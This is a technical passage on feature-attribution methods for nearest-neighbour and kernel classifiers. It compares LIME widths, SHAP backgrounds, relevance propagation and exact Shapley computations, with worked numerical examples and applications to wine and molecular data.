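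SHAP's documentation uses different backgrounds for k-nearest neighbours. The census example uses one row that holds the median of every feature, so any feature on which the query has the median value always scores 0. *Iris classification with scikit-learn* uses all 120 training rows, and the software suggests summarising them by k-means, which replaces groups of rows with their averages. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), a study of a random forest, used 40 real training rows to avoid such averages. Occupations were coded as whole numbers, so an average could be 3.4, which the model would have treated as no occupation.

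Mixing the query with real rows can still produce unrealistic cases, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns a vote for such a case however far away the closest stored examples are.

### LIME and its width

LIME fits a simple model, usually linear, to the classifier's outputs around the query. It generates altered copies $z$ of the query, runs the classifier on each one and looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

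$$\sum_z \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 ,$$

plus a penalty if $g$ uses many features. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Copies at a small distance $D$ from the query count most, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls.

Ribeiro and colleagues' first example is a similarity-based classifier, a Gaussian support vector machine that separates messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of test messages. But one LIME explanation revealed a problem that the accuracy figure didn't, by giving high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

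The width can change the scores completely. In the example with $p$ and $n$, suppose that LIME runs the classifier once on each of the four inputs in the table, and that $D^2$ is the number of replaced features. With $w=\exp(-1/\sigma^2)$ and no penalty, both features get a score of

$$\frac{2w}{1+w}.$$

This is almost 0 for a width of 0.1, 0.29 for a width of 0.75, and close to 1 for a very large width. Only the input with both features replaced has a different label, and a small width gives that input very little weight.

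In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, all the scores were zero because nearly all the weight fell on the query itself. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Their method samples close to the query, so its scores approach the gradient as the width shrinks. They acknowledge that this is useless for a model whose output is a step function, and recommend a larger width for such models, which include a nearest-neighbour vote.

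There is no agreed width. Gaudel and colleagues give LIME's setting for tabular data as 0.75, while *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With two features, the second width would double the example's scores from 0.29 to 0.58. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 random samples per case.

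*OptiLIME* (2020) describes the choice of kernel width as a trade-off, in which a larger width makes the scores more stable between runs but the linear model less accurate. But the theoretical argument that small widths improve accuracy assumes a differentiable model. With a nearest-neighbour vote, the label can be constant within a very small width, so the linear model fits it perfectly but gives no information about the features.

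Adhikari and colleagues measured how well LIME's linear models matched a classifier with $k=1$, in neighbourhoods large enough to include both classes. On a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, the averages were 98, 63 and 61 for three classes of wine. For logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, all three averages were 100. Their method samples around the closest example of the other class, so it does not depend on a fixed width. It still scored about the same as LIME on the two difficult classes, which suggests that the main obstacle for those classes was the shape of the boundary, which a linear model can't follow.

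LIME and SHAP scores also have different units. Patel notes that LIME's software by default sorts each continuous feature into four bins and scores membership in a bin. With binning off, a score is a slope per standard deviation of the feature. SHAP's scores are in the units of the output, such as probability.

### The same query under every method

Here are the scores for the two features in the example, with 1.5 as the reference value wherever a method lets the user choose one:

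| Method | Explaining the label | Explaining the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| LIME, width 0.75 | 0.29, 0.29 | 6, 6 |
| Shapley values | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |

Because the margin is a sum over the features, redundancy no longer hides their effects. Replacing one feature lowers the margin from 8 to 2, and replacing both lowers it to $-4$. Gradient times input is the exception. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that it implicitly uses zero as its reference, and both of the query's values here are zero, so it gives both features a score of zero.

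The methods agree on how to divide the margin because each class has only one stored example. With more examples, the deciding pair can change between the reference and the query, and the methods can then divide the same margin differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate such a switch with the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. For the query $(1,3)$ and a reference of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients give the whole change of 1 to the first feature, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

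## How does relevance propagation explain nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers?

The general-purpose methods have to run the classifier many times because they don't use its internal structure. Bley and colleagues use the stored examples directly. They rewrite the classifier as a small neural network whose output is the margin, then pass the margin back through the layers to the features.

The second step is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It passes the network's output back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the output, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$ and receives a contribution $c_{ik}$ from unit $i$, a simple rule gives unit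 $i$ $R_k\,c_{ik}/\sum_h c_{hk}$. For example, a unit with relevance 10 and contributions of 8 and $-3$ passes back 16 and $-6$. The total is still 10, a property called conservation. But Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone doesn't make the scores unique or meaningful. Dividing the 10 by the absolute size of the contributions gives about 7.3 and 2.7, which also add up to 10 but make the opposing unit look supportive. Relevance propagation is therefore a family of rules, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends justifying the rule chosen for each layer.

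### Rewriting the nearest-neighbour vote

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no layers, so relevance propagation first requires rewriting it as a sequence of layers. Earlier work had done this for related models. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) treated outlier detection as taking a minimum over distances. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) rewrote k-means clustering, which assigns each case to the nearest cluster centre, as a neural network.

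For a classifier, the first layer has one unit for every pair of a positive example $u_i$ and a negative example $u_j$:

$$z_{ij}=\|x-u_j\|^2-\|x-u_i\|^2=(x-m_{ij})^\top w_{ij},$$

where $m_{ij}=(u_i+u_j)/2$ is the midpoint and $w_{ij}=2(u_i-u_j)$. The unit is positive if the query is closer to the positive example. It is linear because the squares of $x$ cancel, as they did when we divided the margin of a single pair.

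Kauffmann and colleagues also considered a first layer that computes plain squared distances. This layer would need far fewer units, but they wouldn't pick out a direction in the input, because distance grows in every direction away from an example. The weights of a pair unit give it a direction, from the negative example to the positive one.

The next two layers select a pair. Let $q=(k+1)/2$ as before, let $\operatorname{rmax}^q$ return the $q$-th largest of a set of numbers, and let $\operatorname{rmin}^q$ return the $q$-th smallest. With $C_+$ and $C_-$ for the positive and negative examples, the layers are

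$$h_j=\operatorname*{rmax}_{i\in C_+}{}^{\!q}\,z_{ij},\qquad g(x)=\operatorname*{rmin}_{j\in C_-}{}^{\!q}\,h_j .$$

For a fixed $j$, the distance to $u_j$ is the same in every $z_{ij}$. The $q$-th largest $z_{ij}$ therefore belongs to the $q$-th closest positive example, and $h_j=\|x-u_j\|^2-(d^+_{(q)})^2$. The second term is now the same for every $j$, so the $q$-th smallest $h_j$ belongs to the $q$-th closest negative example. The output is

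$$g(x)=\big(d^-_{(q)}\big)^2-\big(d^+_{(q)}\big)^2 ,$$

which is the margin defined earlier, so its sign matches the vote.

We can check this on the earlier example with $k=3$, where the positive examples lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 and the negative ones at 1.5, 2.5 and 4. The pair units have these values:

| | Positive at 1 | Positive at 2 | Positive at 3 | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
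| Negative at 1.5 | 1.25 | −1.75 | −6.75 | −1.75 |
| Negative at 2.5 | 5.25 | 2.25 | −2.75 | 2.25 |
| Negative at 4 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 12 |

The second smallest number in the last column is 2.25, the same margin as before.

### Rewriting the support vector machine

In a Gaussian support vector machine, every support vector has some influence, so picking out a single pair would be wrong. Bley and colleagues replace the ranked operations with a smooth maximum and a smooth minimum:

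$$\operatorname{smax}^{\gamma}\{a\}=\frac1\gamma\log\sum_i e^{\gamma a_i},\qquad \operatorname{smin}^{\gamma}\{a\}=-\frac1\gamma\log\sum_i e^{-\gamma a_i}.$$

The smooth maximum of 2 and 1 is about 2.31 for $\gamma=1$ and almost exactly 2 for $\gamma=10$. Each pair unit also gets a bias for the learned weights of its two support vectors:

$$z_{ij}=(x-m_{ij})^\top w_{ij}+\frac1\gamma\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}.$$

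(The paper's supplement prints this bias with a minus sign in one place, but that version would not reproduce the classifier.) Recall that $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the total weighted similarities to the two classes. Taking the smooth maximum over the positive support vectors gives

$$h_j=\|x-u_j\|^2-\frac1\gamma\log\alpha_j+\frac1\gamma\log S_+ ,$$

and the smooth minimum over the negative ones then gives

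$$g(x)=\frac1\gamma\log\frac{S_+}{S_-}.$$

Without an offset, the classifier predicts the positive class when $S_+>S_-$, which is exactly when this logarithm is positive. A positive offset $\theta$ adds to $S_+$ like an extra positive support vector with weight $\theta$ at the query, where the kernel equals 1. A negative offset likewise adds $|\theta|$ to $S_-$.

Both proofs show that the network gives every input the same label as the original classifier, but not that it is the only network that does. For k-nearest neighbours, the squared margin is convenient because it makes the first layer linear. A network that subtracts plain distances would also reproduce every label, but it would lead to different relevance scores. Sarpong and Commey note that non-standard propagation rules can even produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

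### Passing the margin back to the features

The first backward step divides the margin among the pair units. Unit $ij$ receives $R_{ij}=p_i\,p_j\,g(x)$, where the shares $p_i$ sum to 1 over the positive examples and the shares $p_j$ over the negative ones.

For the support vector machine, a setting $\beta$ determines how concentrated the shares are:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\beta z_{ij})}{\sum_{i'}\exp(\beta z_{i'j})},\qquad p_j=\frac{\exp(-\beta h_j)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(-\beta h_{j'})}.$$

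The distance to $u_j$ cancels in the first fraction, so $p_i$ is the same for every $j$. With $\beta=\gamma$, which Bley and colleagues recommend, $p_i$ is the fraction of $S_+$ that comes from support vector $i$. If $\beta=1$, two equally weighted support vectors at squared distances 4 and 5 get 0.73 and 0.27 of the margin. The closer one's share rises towards 1 as $\beta$ grows and falls towards 0.5 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

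For k-nearest neighbours, the setting $\kappa$ controls how many examples share the margin. The examples with ranks $q-\kappa$ to $q+\kappa$ in each class get equal shares, and the rest get nothing. If $\kappa=0$, the whole margin goes to the deciding pair. The recommended value is the largest possible, $\kappa=(k-1)/2$, which spreads the margin over the $k$ closest examples of each class.

These shares can be informative even before they are passed on to the features. Kauffmann and colleagues used clusters that represented handwritten digits and traced the relevance passing through each competing cluster separately. For an image of a 3, the relevance of the top part of the digit came from the competing cluster for 5. In the full explanation, two blank areas at the left edge also supported the label 3, because ink there would turn the digit into an 8.

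The second backward step is harder because the margin and the shares all change as the query moves. Bley and colleagues treat the shares as constants and replace $R_{ij}$ with $p_i\,p_j\,z_{ij}$, which is linear in the features. They consider this approximation especially accurate if one pair dominates, or if examples of the same class lie close together and the classes lie far apart. They then choose a reference on the line from the origin to the midpoint $m_{ij}$. The setting $\eta$, between 0 and 1, determines how far along the line it lies. Each feature is credited with the change in the unit's value as that feature moves from the reference to the query, and adding up all the pairs gives the list of scores:

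$$\mathcal E_\eta(x)=\sum_{i\in C_+}\sum_{j\in C_-}p_i\,p_j\,(x-\eta\,m_{ij})\odot w_{ij}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. Positive scores favour the positive class, so for a query with a negative label one flips all the signs.

A support vector machine with 500 support vectors in each class has 250,000 pairs, but the computer doesn't have to go through them. The scores for any $\eta$ are a mixture of two lists, $\mathcal E_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\mathcal E_0+\eta\,\mathcal E_1$, and each list splits into separate sums over the two classes:

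$$\mathcal E_0=2x\odot\Big(\sum_i p_iu_i-\sum_j p_ju_j\Big),\qquad \mathcal E_1=\sum_j p_j(x-u_j)^2-\sum_i p_i(x-u_i)^2 .$$

The squares here apply to each feature separately, which leaves about 1,000 terms per sum over both classes. Bley and colleagues estimate that the full computation is equivalent to about two evaluations of the original classifier. Sampled SHAP with ten random orders needs more than 100 evaluations for a dataset with 11 features.

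The formulas also reduce to simpler methods in special cases. With $\beta=\gamma$, $\mathcal E_0$ is gradient times input applied to the support vector machine's margin. For k-nearest neighbours with the recommended $\kappa$, $\mathcal E_1$ is the comparison of averages that Vascotto and colleagues use, with squared differences, $k_e=k$ and no final scaling.

It therefore has the same weakness: the scores in $\mathcal E_1$ can add up to a negative number even when the model predicts the positive class. The first backward step conserves the margin, but the approximation in the second step may not. Setting $\kappa=0$ would restore the exact total, but Bley and colleagues found that the largest $\kappa$ consistently performed best in their tests, possibly because removing features changes which examples decide the vote, so it helps to account for several examples.

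The totals can also differ for a support vector machine. If there is only one positive support vector and we add an identical copy with the same weight, $S_+$ doubles and the margin rises by $\log 2/\gamma$, but the scores stay the same. The offset doesn't depend on any feature, yet the extra support vector that represents it matches the query on every feature. A large positive offset therefore makes all the features look like better matches to the positive class than the real support vectors justify.

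### Moving the reference with $\eta$

The three-feature example has one stored example per class, so $\beta$ and $\kappa$ have no effect and we can look at $\eta$ alone. The weights of its only pair unit are $(-6,2,2)$ and the midpoint is $(2.5,0.5,2.5)$.

| $\eta$ | Reference | Margin at the reference | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,0,0)$ | 9 | $(-6,0,4)$ | −2 |
| 0.8 | $(2,0.4,2)$ | 1.8 | $(6,-0.8,0)$ | 5.2 |
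| 1 | $(2.5,0.5,2.5)$ | 0 | $(9,-1,-1)$ | 7 |

Setting $\eta=1$ gives the plain distance split. The query's margin is 7 in every row, and each sum is 7 minus the margin at the reference. The sum in the first row is $-2$ because an input of all zeros would have favoured the predicted class even more, with a margin of 9. It doesn't mean that the model favours the other class for the query.

In this example, $\eta$ can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Feature 1 gets $15\eta-6$, so it opposes the label when $\eta$ is below 0.4 and supports it when $\eta$ is above 0.4. Feature 3 gets $4-5\eta$, which is zero at $\eta=0.8$, the value that Bley and colleagues recommend for k-nearest neighbours. A user who followed the recommendation would report that feature 3 played no part, although leaving it out of the distance would raise the margin by 1.

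They arrived at their recommendations with 130 synthetic datasets of 2,000 cases and 20 features. For each value of $k$ or $\gamma$ they took five datasets on which that value was best, explained 100 test cases in each, and looked for the settings that did best in a deletion test. A high $\eta$ worked well for k-nearest neighbours whatever the value of $k$. Nearly linear support vector machines did best with $\eta=0$, and more strongly curved ones with higher values. For data scaled so that the median distance between two cases is 1, their rule is

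$$\eta=0.4\log_{10}\gamma+0.4,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. It gives 0 for any $\gamma$ up to 0.1 and 0.4 for $\gamma=1$.

This is a reasonable way to find settings for ranking features by the effect of their removal, but it doesn't determine what the scores should mean. If the features are standardised, the origin is the average case, so with $\eta=0$ the scores describe how the query's departures from the average affect the decision. With $\eta=1$, they describe what separates the query from a point halfway between two opposing examples. Someone who wants to know why this patient and not a typical one got the diagnosis may prefer $\eta=0$. An intermediate value such as 0.8 blends the two explanations, and I can't think of an everyday question that corresponds to that blend.

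In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examine the theory behind this kind of step in deep networks, where the reference is called a root point, and prove that if the root points may depend on the input, a suitable choice can justify any explanation. In the three-feature example, for instance, the point $(1,0,-1.5)$ also has a margin of zero, and using it as the reference gives scores of $(0,0,7)$. These scores add up to the full margin, but they assign all the credit to a feature on which the query is closer to the other class. Keeping the reference on the line between the origin and the midpoint rules this out and, within one pair, leaves only $\eta$ to choose, although the line itself is still a choice. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that linear layers allow many root points, and that a root at zero can lie far from the data.

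Sixt and Landgraf's other objection is that the root point may lie where the network behaves differently than at the input. A pair unit is linear everywhere, so its value can be divided exactly among the input features. But with many stored examples, other pairs may decide the label at the root point, and the unit's value there is then no longer the classifier's margin. Newer theory still requires a choice. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) derives propagation from an optimisation problem with conservation as a constraint, and choosing a propagation rule becomes choosing a reference flow through the network.

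### What makes a white wine good?

Bley and colleagues tried the method on a wine dataset from *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties* (Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues, 2009). The dataset contains 4,898 white and 1,599 red samples of Portuguese vinho verde, each with 11 laboratory measurements. At least three tasters graded each wine blind, and the median of their grades is its quality score.

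Cortez and colleagues had already measured which features mattered to a Gaussian support vector machine. They varied one feature over its range while holding the others at their averages, and recorded how much the prediction changed. This ranks the features, but it doesn't show whether more sugar raises or lowers the predicted grade, or whether that effect depends on the wine's other features. Their results suggest that some of the relationships are curved. The support vector machine predicted the grades of 64.6% of the white wines to within half a grade, compared with 51.7% for linear regression.

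Bley and colleagues trained two classifiers, one with $\gamma=0.0001$ and one with $\gamma=0.2$, to separate white wines rated above 5 from those rated below 5. They split the data five ways so that they could explain the decision for each wine using a model that was not trained on it. Then they plotted each feature's score against its value.

The first classifier gave nearly straight lines, as a faithful method should show, because a Gaussian support vector machine with such a small $\gamma$ is almost linear. This is also an easy test, because the rule sets $\eta$ to 0 here. The method is then the same as gradient times input on the margin, which recovers a linear model by construction.

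For wines low in chloride, the measure of salt, the second classifier gave a curved relationship between sugar and the score. Moderate sugar counted in a wine's favour, and very low or high sugar counted against it. In wines with more chloride, extra sugar steadily lowered the score. Acidity raised the scores of sweet wines and seemed to lower those of wines with little sugar. Bley and colleagues suggest that sugar may make salty wines taste saltier, and that sweetness and acidity balance each other.

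If the features are centred on their averages, the curves can peak well below the sugar level at which the margin is highest. This is because the rule gives $\eta\approx0.12$ for this model, so gradient times input makes up 88% of each score. Suppose that the margin depended on sugar as $-(s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the number of standard deviations above average. The margin would be highest at $s=1$, but gradient times input would give sugar a score of $-2s(s-1)$, which is highest at $s=0.5$ and zero at $s=1$.

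The explanations in terms of taste make claims about the tasters as well as the model. Even the saltiest white wine in the data had only 0.35 grams of chloride per litre, measured as sodium chloride, and wines high in chloride may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with salt. A tasting experiment that added salt or sugar to the same wine could test whether either one affects the tasters' judgements. It would be easier to check the model, by changing a wine's sugar value and recomputing the margin. Wine was one of the 11 datasets in the paper's deletion benchmark, but the support vector machine there had $\gamma=10$, for which the rule sets $\eta$ to 0.8.

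### Which atoms give a molecule its dipole moment?

In the second study, Bley and colleagues used a regression model to predict the size of a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its positive and negative charges are distributed. The molecules had the formulas C₇H₁₀O₂ and C₇H₁₁NO, with about 6,000 of each. Molecules with the same formula contain the same atoms, so only the arrangement of those atoms can explain differences in their dipole moments.

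The model predicts a molecule's dipole moment as a weighted sum of Gaussian similarities to the training molecules. The method can treat training molecules with positive weights as one class and those with negative weights as the other. The margin then depends on the ratio $S_+/S_-$, whereas the prediction is the difference $S_+-S_-$. If $S_+=5$ and $S_-=1$, the prediction is 4 and the margin with $\gamma=3$ is 0.54. If the sums are 14 and 10, the prediction is again 4 but the margin is only 0.11. The scores therefore concern whether the prediction is above or below a fixed level, rather than dividing up the predicted dipole moment. That level is zero unless the user subtracts another value first.

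Bley and colleagues described each molecule in two ways. A Coulomb matrix has an entry for each pair of atoms, the product of their nuclear charges divided by the distance between them. A "bag of bonds", as they use it, lists the distances themselves, grouped by the types of atom. The bag of bonds gave slightly smaller average errors for the two groups, 0.465 and 0.403 debye, compared with 0.513 and 0.477 for the Coulomb matrix.

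In the two molecules shown, both descriptions gave positive scores along one direction, with large contributions from oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule. This makes chemical sense, since oxygen attracts negative charge, and a charge far from the centre contributes more to the dipole moment. With the bag of bonds, the scores were higher for medium and long distances, whereas with the Coulomb matrix they were higher for short distances between heavier atoms, such as carbon and oxygen.

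The agreement with chemistry makes the explanations plausible. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a method that always highlighted outlying oxygen atoms would look just as convincing, even for a model that ignored them. The difference between the two descriptions is more informative, because the molecule is the same in both cases and the change in the scores must therefore come from the model or its inputs. The change also goes in the direction that the Coulomb matrix would lead us to expect, since two carbon atoms 1.5 ångströms apart have an entry of $36/1.5=24$, while a carbon and a hydrogen atom 6 ångströms apart have an entry of 1.

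Even this has another possible explanation. With $\gamma=3$, the rule sets $\eta$ to about 0.59, so gradient times input makes up 41% of each score. Unless the entries are centred first, that part grows with the size of the entry, which could favour nearby heavy atoms even if the model were no more sensitive to them. Bley and colleagues ran no deletion test on the dipole models. Such a test could replace the highest-scoring distances with typical values and check whether the predicted dipole moment falls faster than when distances are replaced at random.

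## Are exact Shapley values possible, and are they unique?

SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. For some kernel classifiers, researchers can compute them exactly, even with thousands of features. But two exact methods can give different scores for the same prediction, because the Shapley formula does not specify what the model's output should be when features are missing.

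### The formula and its axioms

Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features. A value function $v(S)$ gives the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

The difference in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With four features, $i$ comes first in a quarter of the orderings, so the empty set has a weight of $1/4$.

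As Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) recount in *RKHS-SHAP*, the economist Lloyd Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(F)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets a score of 0.
- Symmetry: two features that always have the same effect get the same score.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

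Additivity is especially useful for a support vector machine, whose output is a weighted sum of similarities. We can find a feature's score for the similarity to each support vector, multiply it by that vector's label and weight, and add up the results.

Computing the formula directly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, which is 32,768 when $d = 15$ and about $10^{15}$ when $d = 50$. Chemists sometimes describe molecules by more than 5,000 features, for which $2^d$ has over 1,500 digits.

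Shapley's proof also takes the value function as given. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) stress this in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, treating the choice of value function as a separate decision. Two people who choose different value functions can therefore get different scores, even if both satisfy all four axioms and compute correctly.

### Counting shared and differing features

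The chemical methods work on fingerprints, lists of zeros and ones that record whether a molecule contains particular arrangements of atoms. If two molecules share $I$ features, and $D$ features occur in exactly one of them, their Tanimoto similarity is $I/(I+D)$. Features that neither molecule has don't affect it.

Feldmann and Bajorath (2022) introduced SVETA in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel*. The similarity depends only on the number of shared features and the number of differing features. By symmetry, all shared features get the same score, and so do all differing features. SVETA therefore considers each combination of counts once and multiplies its effect by the number of feature sets with those counts. With 20 shared and 20 differing features, there are about a trillion sets but only 441 combinations of counts.

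*Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* (Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath, 2023) applies the same idea to the Gaussian kernel, in a method called SVERAD. Each differing feature adds 1 to the squared distance, so a set with $N_d$ differing features has the value $\exp(-N_d/2\sigma^2)$. The method gives the empty set a value of 0.

Adding a shared feature to a set that already contains other features of the two molecules doesn't change the similarity. If the shared feature comes first, however, the value rises from 0 to 1. This happens in one out of $I+D$ orders, so every shared feature gets a score of

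$$\phi_+=\frac{1}{I+D}.$$

For differing features, Mastropietro and colleagues add up the effects over all combinations of counts, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of features. There is a shortcut. The scores have to add up to the kernel value $K$, and all differing features get the same score, so that score must be

$$\phi_-=\frac{1}{D}\Big(K-\frac{I}{I+D}\Big).$$

SVERAD was checked on 20 random vectors with 15 features against Shapley values computed by listing every set of features. The results agreed to within $10^{-10}$. This confirms that the counting is right, but it can't show whether 0 is the right value for the empty set.

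SVETA and SVERAD both require binary features, as Mastropietro and Bajorath (2024) note in *Protocol to explain support vector machine predictions via exact Shapley value computation*. The scores depend on the kernel because a different kernel makes a different model. In *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution*, Roth and Bajorath (2024) computed exact values for four kernels. The models made comparable predictions for the same compounds, but the features responsible for those predictions differed greatly between models.

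### Replacing a kernel factor by 1

PKeX-Shapley, which Mohammadi and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, also handles continuous features. It applies to product kernels, which multiply one similarity factor per feature. The Gaussian kernel is a product kernel because

$$\exp(-\gamma\|x-u\|^2)=\prod_j k_j(x_j,u_j),\qquad k_j(x_j,u_j)=\exp\!\big(-\gamma(x_j-u_j)^2\big).$$

To remove a feature, PKeX-Shapley replaces its factor by 1. For a Gaussian kernel, this is the same as leaving the feature's term out of the squared distance while keeping the support vectors' weights. If $a_\ell$ is the weight of stored example $u_\ell$ multiplied by its label, the value function is

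$$v(S)=\sum_\ell a_\ell\prod_{j\in S}k_j(x_j,u_{\ell j}).$$

Adding feature $j$ multiplies each product by $k_j$, so each term changes by $k_j-1$ times its previous value. The Shapley value then depends on sums of products over all sets of the same size. With three other features whose factors are $r$, $s$ and $t$, these sums are

$$1,\qquad r+s+t,\qquad rs+rt+st,\qquad rst.$$

They are called elementary symmetric polynomials, and we can compute them without listing the sets. Let $e_q$ be the sum of all products of $q$ factors. If a new factor $z$ joins the list, every product either leaves it out or includes it, so

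$$e_q^{\text{new}}=e_q+z\,e_{q-1}.$$

Updating up to $d$ sums for each of $d$ features takes about $d^2$ steps per stored example.

The score for feature $j$ requires sums that leave out $j$. Recomputing these sums from scratch for each feature would take about $d^3$ steps. PKeX-Shapley instead builds one table of sums from the first feature forwards and another from the last feature backwards, then combines the sums over features before $j$ with those over features after it. This gives all $d$ scores in time proportional to $d^2n$ for $n$ stored examples. The method uses only additions and multiplications, whereas a related technique for decision trees recovers the sums by interpolation and became numerically unstable at around 50 features.

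### Two exact answers for one pair

Mastropietro and colleagues illustrate SVERAD with two short vectors:

$$x=[1\;0\;0\;1\;0],\qquad y=[1\;0\;1\;1\;1].$$

Both have features 1 and 4, only $y$ has features 3 and 5, and neither has feature 2. With $\sigma=1$, the kernel value is $e^{-1}\approx0.368$.

SVERAD gives each shared feature $1/4=0.25$ and each differing feature $(0.368-0.5)/2\approx-0.066$. Feature 2 gets 0. The scores add up to 0.368.

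Under the factor-1 rule, features 1, 2 and 4 have a factor of 1 whether they are present or not, so they all score 0. Whichever differing feature comes first lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.607, a change of $-0.393$. The other then lowers it from 0.607 to 0.368, a change of $-0.239$. Each is equally likely to come first, so both score the average, about $-0.316$. The scores add up to $-0.632$, which is $0.368-1$.

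Both answers are exact, but they differ because SVERAD gives the empty set a value of 0 and the factor-1 rule gives it 1. SVERAD starts from no similarity and credits the features that the two vectors share, while the factor-1 rule starts from perfect similarity and penalises the features on which they differ. Raising the empty set's value by 1 lowers the score of every feature present in either vector by $1/(I+D)$, which is 0.25 here. In the software that Mastropietro and Bajorath describe, the empty set's value is a setting that defaults to 0. Changing it to 1 should produce the factor-1 scores for this pair.

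SVERAD's choice fits the Gaussian kernel less well than the Tanimoto kernel. The Gaussian kernel treats a feature that both molecules lack the same as one that both have. If we recorded absence as 1 and presence as 0, the distance between $x$ and $y$ would stay the same, but only feature 2 would count as shared. SVERAD would then give feature 2 a score of 0.333 and each differing feature $+0.017$ instead of $-0.066$. The factor-1 scores wouldn't change.

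These differences don't cancel out in a classifier. For example, suppose $x$ is the query, $y$ is a positive support vector, and a second, negative support vector has only feature 2. Both support vectors have a weight of 1, and there is no offset.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Positive support vector | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
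| Negative support vector | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| SVERAD | 0.176 | −0.074 | −0.066 | 0.176 | −0.066 | 0.145 |
| Factor-1 rule | 0.259 | 0.259 | −0.316 | 0.259 | −0.316 | 0.145 |
| Split of the margin | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

SVERAD and the factor-1 rule now give the same total, because the 1 that the factor-1 rule adds for the positive support vector cancels the 1 for the negative one. Standard training with an offset has the same effect, because it makes the signed weights sum to zero. But the two methods disagree about whether feature 2 supports the label. The query and the positive support vector both lack feature 2, while the negative one has it, so its absence helps keep the query on the positive side. The factor-1 rule and the split of the margin both reflect this. SVERAD gives no credit for a feature that two vectors both lack, so it counts only feature 2's contribution to the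 similarity with the negative support vector.

The factor-1 rule therefore describes the comparison more accurately for a Gaussian kernel. The convention also affects how we should interpret Mastropietro and colleagues' finding that features absent from a compound contributed little to its prediction.

But the factor-1 rule can give a nonzero score to a feature on which the query is equally far from both support vectors, because PKeX-Shapley explains the support vector machine's output $f$ and not the margin. Suppose there are only two features, A and B. The query matches the positive support vector on A but not the negative one, and differs from both by 1 on B. Feature B adds the same amount to both distances, so its score in the split of the margin is 0. Its factor-1 score is $-0.077$, because the mismatch on B shrinks both similarities and therefore the difference between them.

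### Filling in missing features from data

KernelSHAP fills in missing features with values from background data, and Chau and colleagues found a faster way to do this for kernel models. (The "kernel" in KernelSHAP refers to how it weights feature sets, not to a similarity.) For each stored example, their method, RKHS-SHAP (short for reproducing kernel Hilbert space SHAP), replaces the factors of the missing features with that example's average similarity to the training data on those features, where the factor-1 rule would use 1.

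Using all 32 possible vectors of five binary features as the background gives a third exact answer for the pair $x$ and $y$. Each missing feature has an average factor of $(1+0.607)/2\approx0.803$. The three features on which $x$ and $y$ match, including the one that both lack, get about 0.079 each, and the two differing features get about $-0.101$ each. The scores add up to 0.033, which is the kernel value minus its average of 0.334 over the background.

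In tests on data with two features, RKHS-SHAP and KernelSHAP matched the true values equally well because the two calculations are mathematically equivalent. RKHS-SHAP was much faster when both used the whole training set as background. However, it still has to sample feature sets when there are many features, so its scores are estimates in those cases.

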